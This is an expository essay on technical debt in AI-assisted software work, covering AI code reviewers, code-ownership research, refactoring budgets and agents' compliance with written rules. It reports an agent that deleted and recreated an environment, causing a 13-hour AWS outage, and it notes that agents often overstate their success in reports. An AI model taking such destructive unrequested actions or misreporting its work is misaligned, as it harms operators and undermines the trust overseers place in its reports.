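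A different model may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models picking wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. These were mostly multiple-choice questions, where models can only be wrong in a few ways. But *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar pattern in open-ended reviews of scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of human reviewers.

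Yang and colleagues tested whether more reviewers help with code. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review each change, then tried six variations, three of which appear in the table.

| Reviewer | Bugs that people had caught | Bugs that people had missed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One review** | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| **Three reviews by the same model, combined** | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| **Three reviews by different models, combined** | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
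| **One review, with a prompt to be comprehensive** | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

The panel of different models, which included one from Anthropic, did no better than three runs of the same model. Models from different companies may miss many of the same issues, or the agent combining the reviews may have discarded good findings that only one reviewer had made. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that models differ. They ran a simple review system with three combinations of models, and each found 48 of the expert-labelled issues, but the sets were not identical. The cheapest improvement in the table was to ask one reviewer for everything it had found.

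The author and the reviewer can also miss the same error because they have the same information. Yang and colleagues describe a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, that contained an incorrect condition. Every model they tested approved the change, because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Agents often overstate their success in reports, so an AI reviewer that trusts the author's description will tend to approve the author's mistakes. Yang and colleagues also found that agents used only about 8% of their steps to run the code they were reviewing.

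Independent information might help more than another model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that reviewers with similar training will repeat the author's errors unless they can check the code against something independent, such as a written specification. It cites a company trial in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it worked from specifications that people had written. For the payment module, the team could give the reviewing agent the planning document that lists Swiss francs for next year. The agent could then notice that the module can't support them, even if the same model wrote the module. This works only if somebody has written down the plan and knows to check payment changes against it.

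## Code ownership as a corrective

Whoever looks after the payment module is the person most likely to remember the Swiss plan and check payment changes against it. Ownership also raises $C$ in the inequality for deliberate shortcuts. $C$ is the programmer's loss if someone traces a shortcut to her, which includes her own time.

Whether a shortcut saves the code's owner time depends on how much of the later work she does. Hard-coding the euro saves 3 days at first but adds 10 days of work over twenty later changes. If the owner makes all twenty, she ends up 7 days worse off. If she makes only six, or 30% of them, and colleagues make the rest, she breaks even. Ownership therefore gives her a selfish reason to build soundly only if she expects to stay and do at least about a third of the later work.

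An owner also remembers why the code is written as it is. She may know that large refunds wait a day because the shop once paid a fraudster twice, while a newcomer might think the delay is pointless and remove it. And her reputation suffers when the module overcharges someone, because colleagues know whom to ask about it.

### Ownership and failures in Windows

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined whether strongly owned parts of Windows Vista and Windows 7 failed less often. For each compiled program file, it measured ownership as the share of commits made by the top contributor. It also counted minor contributors, people who had made less than 5% of the commits. Both measures are based on who changed the code, which may not be the person the company held responsible for it.

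Koana, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams*, repeated the analysis on nine projects at Brightsquid, which provides secure messaging for doctors and dentists. The table compares their average results with the Windows figures, taken from Wilson's (2011) review of the original paper. A rank correlation of 1 means that components with more of one thing always have more of the other, and −1 means that they always have less.

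| Correlation with bugs or failures | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release | Brightsquid, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top contributor's share** | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 | −0.63 |
| **Minor contributors** | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| **All contributors** | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| **Lines of code** | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

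In Windows, the number of minor contributors correlated more strongly with failures than the top contributor's share did, and this correlation remained after Bird and colleagues controlled for other known influences on quality. The relationship appears weak in the post-release data for Windows 7 partly because many components had no reported failures yet.

Minor contributors made little difference at Brightsquid, but this may be because of how they were counted. Someone who has changed a file once falls below the 5% threshold only if the file has had more than 20 commits. Brightsquid's largest project had about four commits per file, so few files could have had a minor contributor. When Koana and colleagues raised the threshold to 50%, the correlation rose to 0.47. Their averages also give a project with six files the same weight as one with more than 300.

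Studies of other software disagree about how much ownership matters. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found a link between ownership and quality in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox, though its strength varied. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) confirmed the link for source files and directories in Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. About 74% of the files it flagged using ownership measures alone had a bug, but these were only 38% of all the files with bugs.

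Open-source projects gave weaker results. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, tested seven Java systems with two definitions of a component and two time periods. In the most favourable setting, fewer than half of the systems showed a clear correlation between ownership and faults, and in the least favourable none did. Component size accounted for much of the correlation they found. In the build tool Apache Ant, the correlation between minor contributors and faults fell from 0.67 to 0.39 once they allowed for size. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, then identified bug fixes by hand in seven projects in six programming languages. They did find a link, but ownership added little to predictions based on a component's size, number of recent changes and number of developers.

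Bugs could also weaken ownership, since a file with many bugs attracts people to fix them, which lowers the top contributor's share. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out of their ownership measure and got nearly the same results, so this cannot fully explain the link. A file's difficulty might still both draw in more people and cause more bugs. The decisive test would be to assign owners to some components and see whether those components improve, but *Code Ownership* (2024) states that no study had examined whether enforcing strong ownership lowers the risk of defects.

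The evidence so far concerns defects, and the hard-coded euro becomes a defect only when the shop opens in Switzerland. There is less evidence about the effort of changing code. *Governing the Commons* (2024), a study of ownership and duplicated code, reports from earlier research that poor code particularly slows down people who own little of it. If that is right, the extra half day per change is an average. The owner, who knows where the euros are, might lose an hour, and a newcomer a whole day. Ownership would then reduce the interest as well as discourage the debt. The same paper mentions an analysis of 56 responses, covering 509 developers, in which collective ownership combined with coding standards was associated with better technical quality. So one owner per file may not be the only arrangement that works.

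### Why people repair their own debt

In *Do practitioners intentionally self-fix Technical Debt and why?*, Tan, Feitosa and Avgeriou (2021) surveyed open-source contributors about debt they had introduced and later removed. Tan had already found in source code that the person who introduced a piece of debt removed it in more than two thirds of cases, and the survey was meant to find out whether people did this on purpose. It went to 7,638 contributors to 17 projects and received 181 valid answers.

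Almost half of respondents (48%) said they regularly repaid their own technical debt. They gave 25 reasons in their own words. The two most common, each given by about 20% of respondents, were a sense of responsibility and the wish to avoid worse consequences later. One wrote "I feel ownership over the code" and added that it was better to remove the debt before it caused harm. Ownership should work partly through these two motives, because people expect to deal with the consequences themselves and feel answerable for what they wrote even when nobody is checking.

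Attachment to the project made more difference than skill. Among contributors with at least 500 commits, 98% said that they repaid their own technical debt at least when it was essential, compared with 80% of those with ten or fewer. Contributors with five or more years in the project also repaid it significantly more often than those with less than one, but years of experience as a software developer made no significant difference. These results are consistent with people repairing code that they will have to work with again.

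The survey is weak evidence about how much debt people repair. Only 2.4% of those invited replied, and people who care about debt were probably more likely to reply. Someone with 500 commits has also had more chances to create debt and come back to it. Tan's earlier analysis found that the programmers who introduced the debt often fixed defects but tended to leave test and design debt to others. The hard-coded euro is design debt, so a programmer's sense of responsibility may be weakest for the shortcuts that ownership is supposed to prevent.

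### An agent that keeps the module for five years

A coding agent usually has no career to protect. It also usually has no memory of earlier tasks, so it would not know why refunds wait a day. Its maker may release a successor before anyone has to do the extra work. The two versions of Claude in the comparison of AI reviewers came out about five months apart, and at that pace about twelve versions would come out during the life of a module that lasts five years.

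Commit counts would still make such an agent look like a strong owner. If one agent account makes every change to the payment module, the top contributor's share is 100% and there are no minor contributors. By the Windows study's measures, this is the strongest possible ownership, even though each change may come from a run that knows no more about the module than a newcomer does. A team should treat such an agent as a minor contributor, however many commits it has made.

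Memory is the easiest of these gaps to close. Suppose a team gives one agent a lasting record of its work and tells it that it will make every change to the payment module for five years, about four a year and twenty in all. Like the programmer, it can hard-code the euro and save 3 days now, or build soundly and save 10 days later.

Knowing this does not settle what it will do. Let $w$ be the weight the agent gives to a day of its own later work, compared with a day of work now, and $n$ the number of later changes. An agent that weighs its own effort builds soundly when

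$$0.5\,w\,n > 3$$

With twenty changes, $w$ has to be above 0.3. For an agent that ignores its later work, $w$ is zero, and no number of changes will make a difference. If the agent gives no weight to present effort either, the inequality does not apply, because it has no reason to save the 3 days. Memory supplies the number of changes but not the weight, which most likely has to come from training.

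An experiment could separate an owner's motive for good work from other motives. Researchers would give a coding agent the same task many times and vary only what it reads about later changes to the code.

| What the agent reads | If it weighs its own later effort | If it weighs the team's effort | If it weighs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It will make the next twenty changes** | Sound module | Sound module | No preference |
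| **Another agent will make them** | Shortcut | Sound module | No preference |
| **Nobody will change the module again** | Shortcut | Shortcut | No preference |

Only a difference between the first two rows would show that ownership itself affects how the agent builds. If the agent builds soundly in both, telling it that the module will change is useful, but naming it as the owner adds nothing.

A difference between those rows could still be a response to wording. Models learn from text in which people take more care over things they will have to maintain, so a sentence about ownership might lead an agent to write careful code without weighing effort at all. Researchers could check by varying the number of expected changes from two to forty. An agent with a $w$ of 1 should switch to the sound module at about six changes, and one with a $w$ of 0.5 at about twelve. If the agent is only responding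 to the wording, the effect should be much the same at every number. Asking the agent whether it would mind the extra work would tell them little, since it could give either answer without acting on it.

In the closest existing result, from Deaconu and colleagues, a prompt about reducing later maintenance did not make code measurably easier to maintain. But the prompt did not specify who would maintain the code, and the models answered only once and had no later work to do.

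A team might not want an agent with an owner's motive. A programmer who is about to change jobs has less reason to build soundly, and so would an agent that weighs only its own effort, once it learned that a new model would replace it next month. An agent that weighs the team's effort would still have reason to build soundly. It also needs no personal memory to make the right choice, as long as it knows that the module will change.

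Memory would still help by preserving knowledge. After four changes that each took half a day too long, the agent's notes might lead it to suggest removing the hard-coded euro. But a successor model or a person could read the same notes. A team that assigns the module to an agent for five years is then mostly assigning it to a set of notes, which the team can keep in the code base for whichever model comes next.

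### A person who answers for the change

Teams that cannot hold an AI agent responsible for its code can make a person responsible instead. Amazon's online shop reportedly did this after a series of outages. A briefing note seen by the *Financial Times* and quoted in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind the incidents, and required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any such change.

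The rule gives the decision to an owner who has a reputation to lose and probably knows more about what can go wrong. But if four colleagues each produced as much code as the developers in He and colleagues' study did by April 2026, she would have about 10,800 lines a month to read, which takes 54 hours at 200 lines an hour. If she has only ten hours, she must either hold back most of the changes or approve them unread, and approving them unread would leave her to blame for problems without preventing many of them.

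Seniority may also be the wrong qualification for judging an agent's changes. Bird and colleagues recommended that teams review changes by minor contributors more carefully, and that these contributors first discuss their plans with developers who know the component. Tan and colleagues found that involvement in a project mattered but general experience did not. A junior programmer who has maintained the payment module for two years may be better able to assess an agent's change to it than a senior one who has never opened it.

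A developer can know a module well without having written much of it. *Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality*, a study of the open-source projects Qt and OpenStack, counts reviewing as well as writing towards ownership, because reviewers often suggest alternative solutions or update a change themselves. By that measure, a person who reviews everything an agent does to a module can own it even if the agent writes every line.

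Orosz argues that the engineer who runs an agent is responsible for what it does, just as nobody blames a text editor when a programmer deletes two lines and crashes a server. He cites a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's agent Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and interrupted an AWS service for 13 hours. But a text editor deletes only what the programmer selects, and Orosz adds that agents can cause havoc in ways developers don't understand until it happens. Holding the engineer responsible gives her a reason to restrict the agent's permissions in advance, but it does not help her foresee a particular decision or catch a shortcut she can't recognise.

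Open-source projects have a different problem, since the person who submits a change may never return. In many of them, a few core developers accept changes from outside contributors and then have to maintain the code. A project could require contributors to disclose their use of AI and to name someone who answers for the code. Disclosure would help the core developers decide what to read closely, but naming someone helps little if that person has left by the time the code causes problems, because the core developer who accepted the change will be the one still there to deal with them.

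Companies can also undermine their own ownership rules. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that performance reviews there consider how much each engineer uses AI, and that low usage counts against someone whose impact already seems low. This gives such an engineer a reason to have an agent write more code, and reading it all carefully would slow her down. Making her the owner of the payment module will change what she does only if her reviewers also consider how the module fares a year later.

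### Owning code that nobody understands

Holding a person responsible for an agent's code assumes that she can judge it. If the agent wrote the payment module and she only skimmed it, she may not know any better than a stranger what a change will break. Margaret-Anne Storey, a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, calls this loss of understanding cognitive debt. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is in the minds of the developers, who may no longer know what the program is supposed to do or how to change it. Storey builds on the computer scientist Peter Naur, who held that a program is a theory in its developers' minds and that the source code is only part of it.

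Cognitive debt can slow changes even when the code has no flaws. The refund delay in the payment module might be cleanly written in a single place, but if nobody remembers the fraud it prevents, the next person to work on it either spends a day finding out why it exists or removes it and allows the fraud again.

Storey's main evidence is a course in which students build a start-up's product in one term. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. In *From Technical Debt to Triple Debt*, a Tech Lead Journal interview, she adds that she had encouraged the students to use AI, and that at first they worked faster than any group she had seen. She also says that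 the team didn't know which member to ask about which part, and that another team noticed the danger itself and started parts of its product over.

This observation comes from one course, without a comparison group. The stalled team's code may well have been messy too, and a team that had written as much code by hand under the same pressure might also have got stuck. Storey acknowledges that the problem is old. She once returned to her own program after three months of teaching and could not remember how it worked. She claims that agents speed up this loss of understanding because developers can generate code without the deliberate effort needed to understand it.

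Borg and colleagues found no significant slowdown among developers who extended AI-assisted code, but their experiment can't test this claim because everyone in its second phase was new to the code and had no understanding of it to lose. A better test would bring the original developers back after three months and compare those who wrote the code themselves with those who used an agent to write it.

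One reply to Storey is that a team can now restore its understanding quickly, because an agent can read the module and explain it. Suppose a person needs two days to learn the module alone and half a day with an agent's help. If five people each have to learn it once, using the agent saves seven and a half days in total. A team might then sensibly let its understanding lapse and rebuild it when somebody needs it.

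The reply works better for what the code does than for why it does it. An agent can list every calculation that assumes euros, and the programmer can check the list by running the code. But if nobody recorded the fraud that led to the refund delay, an agent can only guess the reason for the delay. Storey calls such missing records of goals and decisions intent debt. Her students could not always say why their product had a particular feature, and their agents, which lacked the same information, broke more and more as the products grew. An agent's explanations can also be wrong, as many of the agents' reports on their own work were, and someone who has never understood the module will find that hard to notice.

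Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, and that teams should record why they made it. A team that followed this literally could ship only as much code as its members can read, so it could not match the pace of the OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes. For many shortcuts, it may be enough for an owner to know a module's limits, what it will soon need to do, and what depends on it. The owner of the payment module could leave much of the code unread and still know that it handles one currency, that the shop will soon need two, and which other systems read its sales records. A team could test her understanding by asking her before each change which parts it will affect, then comparing her answer with the parts it actually affects.

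Strong ownership also carries a risk. The Windows results support having a few people who know a component well, but Storey counts growing reliance on what one or two people know as a warning sign. Greiler and colleagues note that Microsoft's Office division encourages engineers to move around the company, which spreads ownership among many people. If one person owns the payment module and an agent writes it, she may be the only one who knows about the fraud. After she moves on, the next owner can rely only on what she told somebody or wrote down.

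## Refactoring budgets and written standards as correctives

A refactoring budget can give an owner who knows exactly where the payment module assumes euros the four free days needed to change it. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) describes several ways to set one up: a team can reserve a percentage of every sprint for repairs, set aside one sprint in every few, run a separate repair project, or repair a component whenever a feature requires changing it.

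A programmer who spends 20% of each ten-day sprint on repairs has two days per sprint, so she needs two sprints to remove the hard-coded euro. Repairing code alongside features puts the time into code that people are changing, which is the only place where debt slows them down. But it makes features look slow. If she removes the hard-coded euro while adding a discount, the discount takes five days instead of a day and a half.

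### Why teams rarely keep the time free

Repairs are easy to cut when a deadline approaches because a manager reviewing finished features won't notice a missing repair. In *What's behind tight deadlines?* (2021), a study of the business causes of technical debt, survey respondents again ranked tight deadlines first among the management causes, followed by a preference for features over quality.

Cutting the refactoring budget is like taking out a loan on poor terms. Suppose the shop changes the payment module twice a sprint, and the hard-coded euro adds a day of work each sprint. If the programmer gives up this sprint's two repair days, she gains two days before the deadline but spends three later, two on the repair and one on the extra work caused by the delay. That may be sensible before an important launch, but a team that does it every sprint never makes the repair and loses about 26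 days a year.

Some teams have no refactoring budget and repair code in leftover time. Developers in the embedded systems industry told Li and colleagues that they made small repairs if a sprint had time to spare, or fixed a problem once it had annoyed them often enough. One reason they gave for leaving debt alone was "if it already works, why make it better?" Hurried sprints leave the least time for repairs and probably create the most debt.

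Even a refactoring budget that is never cut to meet a deadline can be small compared with the debt. The French employment agency had 14 developers and an estimated 2,000 working days of repairs. If each developer spent a fifth of a 220-day year on those repairs, the work would take more than three years, assuming nobody added new code smells.

### Which debts teams repay

Much of the evidence on repayment comes from InsighTD, the international survey project behind Ramač and colleagues' figures on deadlines. Freire, Rios and colleagues (2023), in *Software practitioners' point of view on technical debt payment*, analysed 653 responses from six countries and found that teams had left most of the debts unpaid, even though the debts had significantly affected their projects. DX's *Developers' Perspectives on Technical Debt Payment*, a newsletter summary of the paper, puts the repaid share at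 40%.

Some teams chose not to repay their debt because they were focused on short-term goals or their organisation wasn't interested in repaying it. Others wanted to repay it but lacked the time, money or people. An earlier paper from the project, *Surveying Software Practitioners on Technical Debt Payment Practices* (2020), found that most of the practices teams use to repay debt are technical, but that they usually cite non-technical reasons for not repaying it. Cheap coding agents could therefore help a team that lacks the resources for repairs, but they would do little for one whose managers don't want the repairs done.

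DX also describes a problem at the software company Atlassian, where team leaders knew what needed fixing but didn't feel they had permission to work on it. The company therefore told its developers to spend 10% of their time fixing whatever made their daily work worse. DX gives no figures on the results.

In *Beyond the Code*, Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) studied 286 closed issues that developers of five open-source projects, mainly VS Code and GitLab, had labelled as technical debt. The median debt issue took 16.7 days to close, compared with 4.0 days for all issues, although the code changes were about the same size (18 and 20 lines). The sample leaves out debts that nobody repaid, so it understates how long debt waits.

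Writing 18 lines can't account for the extra time. Debt issues attracted more comments, so some of the delay may have been discussion, and some probably came from low priority. An agent could write the 18 lines in minutes, but the issue would stay open until somebody decided to deal with it.

### Fridays at OpenAI

The OpenAI team whose product contains only agent-written code started with a refactoring budget that many human teams would envy. According to Lopopolo, the engineers spent every Friday, 20% of the week, cleaning up "AI slop". He reports that this "didn't scale", and some arithmetic shows why. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, three engineers merged about 52 a week. With an eight-hour day, their three Fridays came to 24 hours, so the clean-up time for each change was

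$$\frac{3 \times 8 \times 60}{3 \times 3.5 \times 5} \approx 27\ \text{minutes}$$

If each engineer's output doubles, only about 14 minutes of clean-up time remain per change. Hiring doesn't help, because each new engineer adds another 17 or 18 changes a week along with another Friday for clean-up. To keep 27 minutes per change, the team would have to spend two days a week on clean-up at twice the output, and the whole week at five times the output. The figure of 52 changes a week is approximate. The team made roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, or nearly 70 a week, which would leave about 21 minutes for each.

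Edward Anderson, a University of Texas professor who, with two colleagues, interviewed dozens of programmers, advises teams to spend more time removing technical debt if AI makes them create it faster. His advice, reported in Texas McCombs' *AI Is Quick but Risky for Updating Old Software*, is reasonable for a modest increase in output. At OpenAI's pace, people who did the repairs themselves would soon need more hours than they have in a week.

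Waiting until Friday also gave bad code time to spread. Lopopolo writes that Codex, the team's agent, copies patterns it finds in the code base, including poor ones. At about ten changes a day, a hard-coded euro merged on Monday morning could serve as a model for some 40 more changes before the clean-up. A daily scan would reduce that to about ten.

The team therefore wrote its standards into the code base as "golden principles", rules mechanical enough for a program or an agent to check. One rule is to prefer shared packages over new helper code written by an agent. Another is not to guess the structure of incoming data. The team turned some rules into linters, static analysis programs that reject code that breaks a rule, and wrote their error messages as repair instructions for the agent. On a regular schedule, agents scan the code for violations, update a quality grade for each part of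 the product and submit small refactoring pull requests. Engineers can review most of these in under a minute.

For the payment module, the rule might be that every amount carries its currency and that currency codes appear only in the shop's settings. A linter would reject any new calculation containing "EUR", with an error message explaining that the currency should be passed in as a value. A scheduled agent would find existing calculations that break the rule and submit repairs. Even if agents proposed one repair for every change the team merged, the team would spend about an hour a week checking them, at a minute each, instead of 24 hours.

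This is one team's experience over five months, and the account comes from the company that sells the agent. Lopopolo doesn't report how much debt the code contained before and after the new system, or whether later features took longer to build. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds no explanation of how the team verified that the product behaves correctly.

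The team started from an empty repository and worked on its rules and tools for five months, so other teams shouldn't expect quick results. Böckeler doubts the effort would always be worthwhile for older code. She compares it to running static analysis on a code base for the first time and being overwhelmed by alerts.

### Repairs that need no motive

Refactoring budgets may still suit agents better than ownership does, because refactoring happens after the shortcut is in the code. It works even if the author didn't care about later changes or recognise the shortcut, as long as somebody finds and repairs it.

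Programmers' motives affect whether they do repairs, since the work is often dull and seldom rewarded. A programmer who spends every Friday on repairs has fewer features to show at her next performance review. An agent has no career to hold back, and nobody has to persuade it to take a dull task. Its repairs needn't delay its features either, because the team can start a separate run for them.

The repairs take up reviewers' time. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at the financial data company Bloomberg that has agents improve code through small pull requests. The agents list possible repairs from static analysis warnings, TODO comments, missing tests and other sources, sort them by how much they would help and how easy they would be to review, and submit them one at a time.

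In three months, one team received 39 of these pull requests and merged 32. Half of the 39 were closed within 2 hours and 14 minutes. Four of the seven rejected ones were duplicates, created when someone reran the tool before anyone had reviewed its previous change. The team aimed for no more than one pull request a day. Williams and colleagues, most of whom work at Bloomberg, conclude that human review is a far greater bottleneck than agents' coding speed.

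Deadlines can also undermine a refactoring budget. Even if no manager cancels the scheduled repairs, reviewers who are short of time can leave them waiting while they merge features. At Bloomberg, some repairs waited up to four working days when the team had little time for reviews.

Limited review time also influences what agents repair. All 39 pull requests came from the groups that were easy to review, and 26 dealt with violations of a Python linter's rules. Repairs that would help a lot but were hard to review stayed on the list. Removing the hard-coded euro would probably be one of these, because a reviewer has to check every calculation and find out what other systems do with the stored sales. One engineer who answered a questionnaire about the tool noted that some code smells need large-scale refactoring, which seemed to be outside the tool's scope.

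### What agents' refactoring improves

Agents refactor often, but most of their refactoring has little effect that static analysis can measure. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 3,907 commits in open-source Java projects in which an agent explicitly set out to refactor. The median change in the number of code smells was zero, but the average number fell, which suggests that a small share of the commits accounted for most of the improvement.

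The agents did best when they restructured code. Refactorings that changed both a method's contents and its signature (the part that other code relies on) shortened classes by a median of about 15 lines. Renaming, which was very common, made little measurable difference, though clearer names may still help readers.

The agents also refactored for different reasons than people report. About 1% of their refactoring commits were meant to remove duplication, compared with 13.7% of refactoring in an earlier study of human developers. Every calculation in the payment module assumes euros, and an agent told only to tidy the module might give its variables better names without removing that repeated assumption.

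More specific instructions help, with some drawbacks. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 programming contest solutions twice, once using only the model's own judgment and once with access to a CodeScene tool that listed the code smells and gave each file a CodeHealth score. The table shows how the results changed with the tool.

| Share of refactorings that | C++ | Java | Python |
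|---|---|---|---|
| **passed the tests** | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
| **raised the CodeHealth score** | 30.6% → 69.6% | 46.9% → 81.8% | 43.0% → 77.2% |
| **did both** | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |

With the tool, the agent spent less of its effort on renaming and more on splitting long methods into shorter ones. In Java, splitting rose from 6% of its refactoring operations to 45%. These runs used three to five times as many tokens. Because the parts of a split method have to pass data to each other, the number of Java methods with too many arguments also rose, from 1,080 to 4,825.

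The score somewhat overstates the improvement, since the agent was working towards the measure the researchers used to judge it. Borg also works for CodeScene. The files were short programs that nobody has to maintain, and the agent used a fairly small open-weight model, so a team with a stronger model and a real product might get quite different results.

Between 18% and 40% of these repair attempts failed the tests or produced no working program, which is a warning for any team that wants to automate repairs. The researchers had hidden the tests from the agent to imitate a poorly tested code base. An agent that can run good tests would catch many of these mistakes itself.

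The tool's guidance made a successful refactoring less likely for files with very low initial scores (below 4.9 in C++ and 7.1 in Python, on a scale from 1 to 10), mainly because the agent broke more programs. A team would most want help with these files, but it may need people to do the first repairs on them, or at least to write tests for them.

Repairs might still save money in code that only agents read. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests written by agents, found an association between the CodeHealth score and the number of tokens that agents used to review the changes. If poor code causes the extra token use, a refactoring budget can pay for itself. The association alone doesn't prove causation, because code with low scores may simply do more complicated things.

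### Whether agents follow written rules

Scheduled repairs work best if agents also stop adding the same flaws. Many teams write their rules in a context file such as AGENTS.md, which an agent reads before it starts work. Lopopolo's team first used one large file, but it left less room for the task, went out of date and made every rule look equally important. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points the agent to more detailed documents.

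Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested how well agents follow such files. They collected 621 versions of context files from 268 public repositories and 6,541 commits that agents made while those versions were in force. A language model picked out the instructions and wrote small programs to check whether a commit followed them. The programs could check 2,053 instructions against at least one commit.

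On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. A team that checks a few instructions and finds that agents follow them would learn little about the others.

Instructions about testing fared worse than those about details of the code (49.2% versus 63.6%). Instructions about architecture, which are the most relevant to design debt, averaged only 38.2%, but there were just 40 of them, and the difference from other categories could be due to chance.

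The figures are rough. About a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so agents could only score 0% or 100% on them. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that 27 didn't implement the instruction correctly. Some were too strict, for instance treating an example in the file as a requirement. Others passed any commit that contained no evidence either way. The programs also examined whole files, so an agent could fail a check because of code that was already there.

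The study has no comparison with agents that hadn't read the rule. If a file specifies a common naming style, an agent may have used that style without the file, so its compliance doesn't show that the file had any effect. An unusual rule that agents never follow is more informative, because it shows that writing the rule down wasn't enough. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment in which context files written by developers slightly improved agents' success at resolving issues, while files written by language models slightly reduced it. The files raised the cost by about 20%.

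The team at Bloomberg instructed its agent to keep changes to about ten lines, but the median change was 37 lines and the largest was 168. The team raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything longer. Lopopolo's team similarly turns a rule into a linter when documentation falls short. An agent may overlook a rule in a context file, but an automatic check can still block the merge.

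However, a check can enforce only the rules somebody has thought to write. Once a programmer has noticed the hard-coded euro, a linter can find every "EUR" outside the settings, but it would still accept a calculation that rounds every price to two decimal places, although the Japanese yen has no cents. Nobody would write a rule against that rounding until the shop planned to sell in Japan or a customer there complained. A linter also can't check whether the module will meet the shop's needs next year, because that depends on business plans.

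Written standards can spread a mistake. Suppose the context file has a rule that all amounts are in euros, which was true when someone wrote it but no longer is. Agents that follow the rule will hard-code the euro in every new calculation, and the scheduled scan will find no violations. The team has to change the rule before it can use agents to remove the debt.
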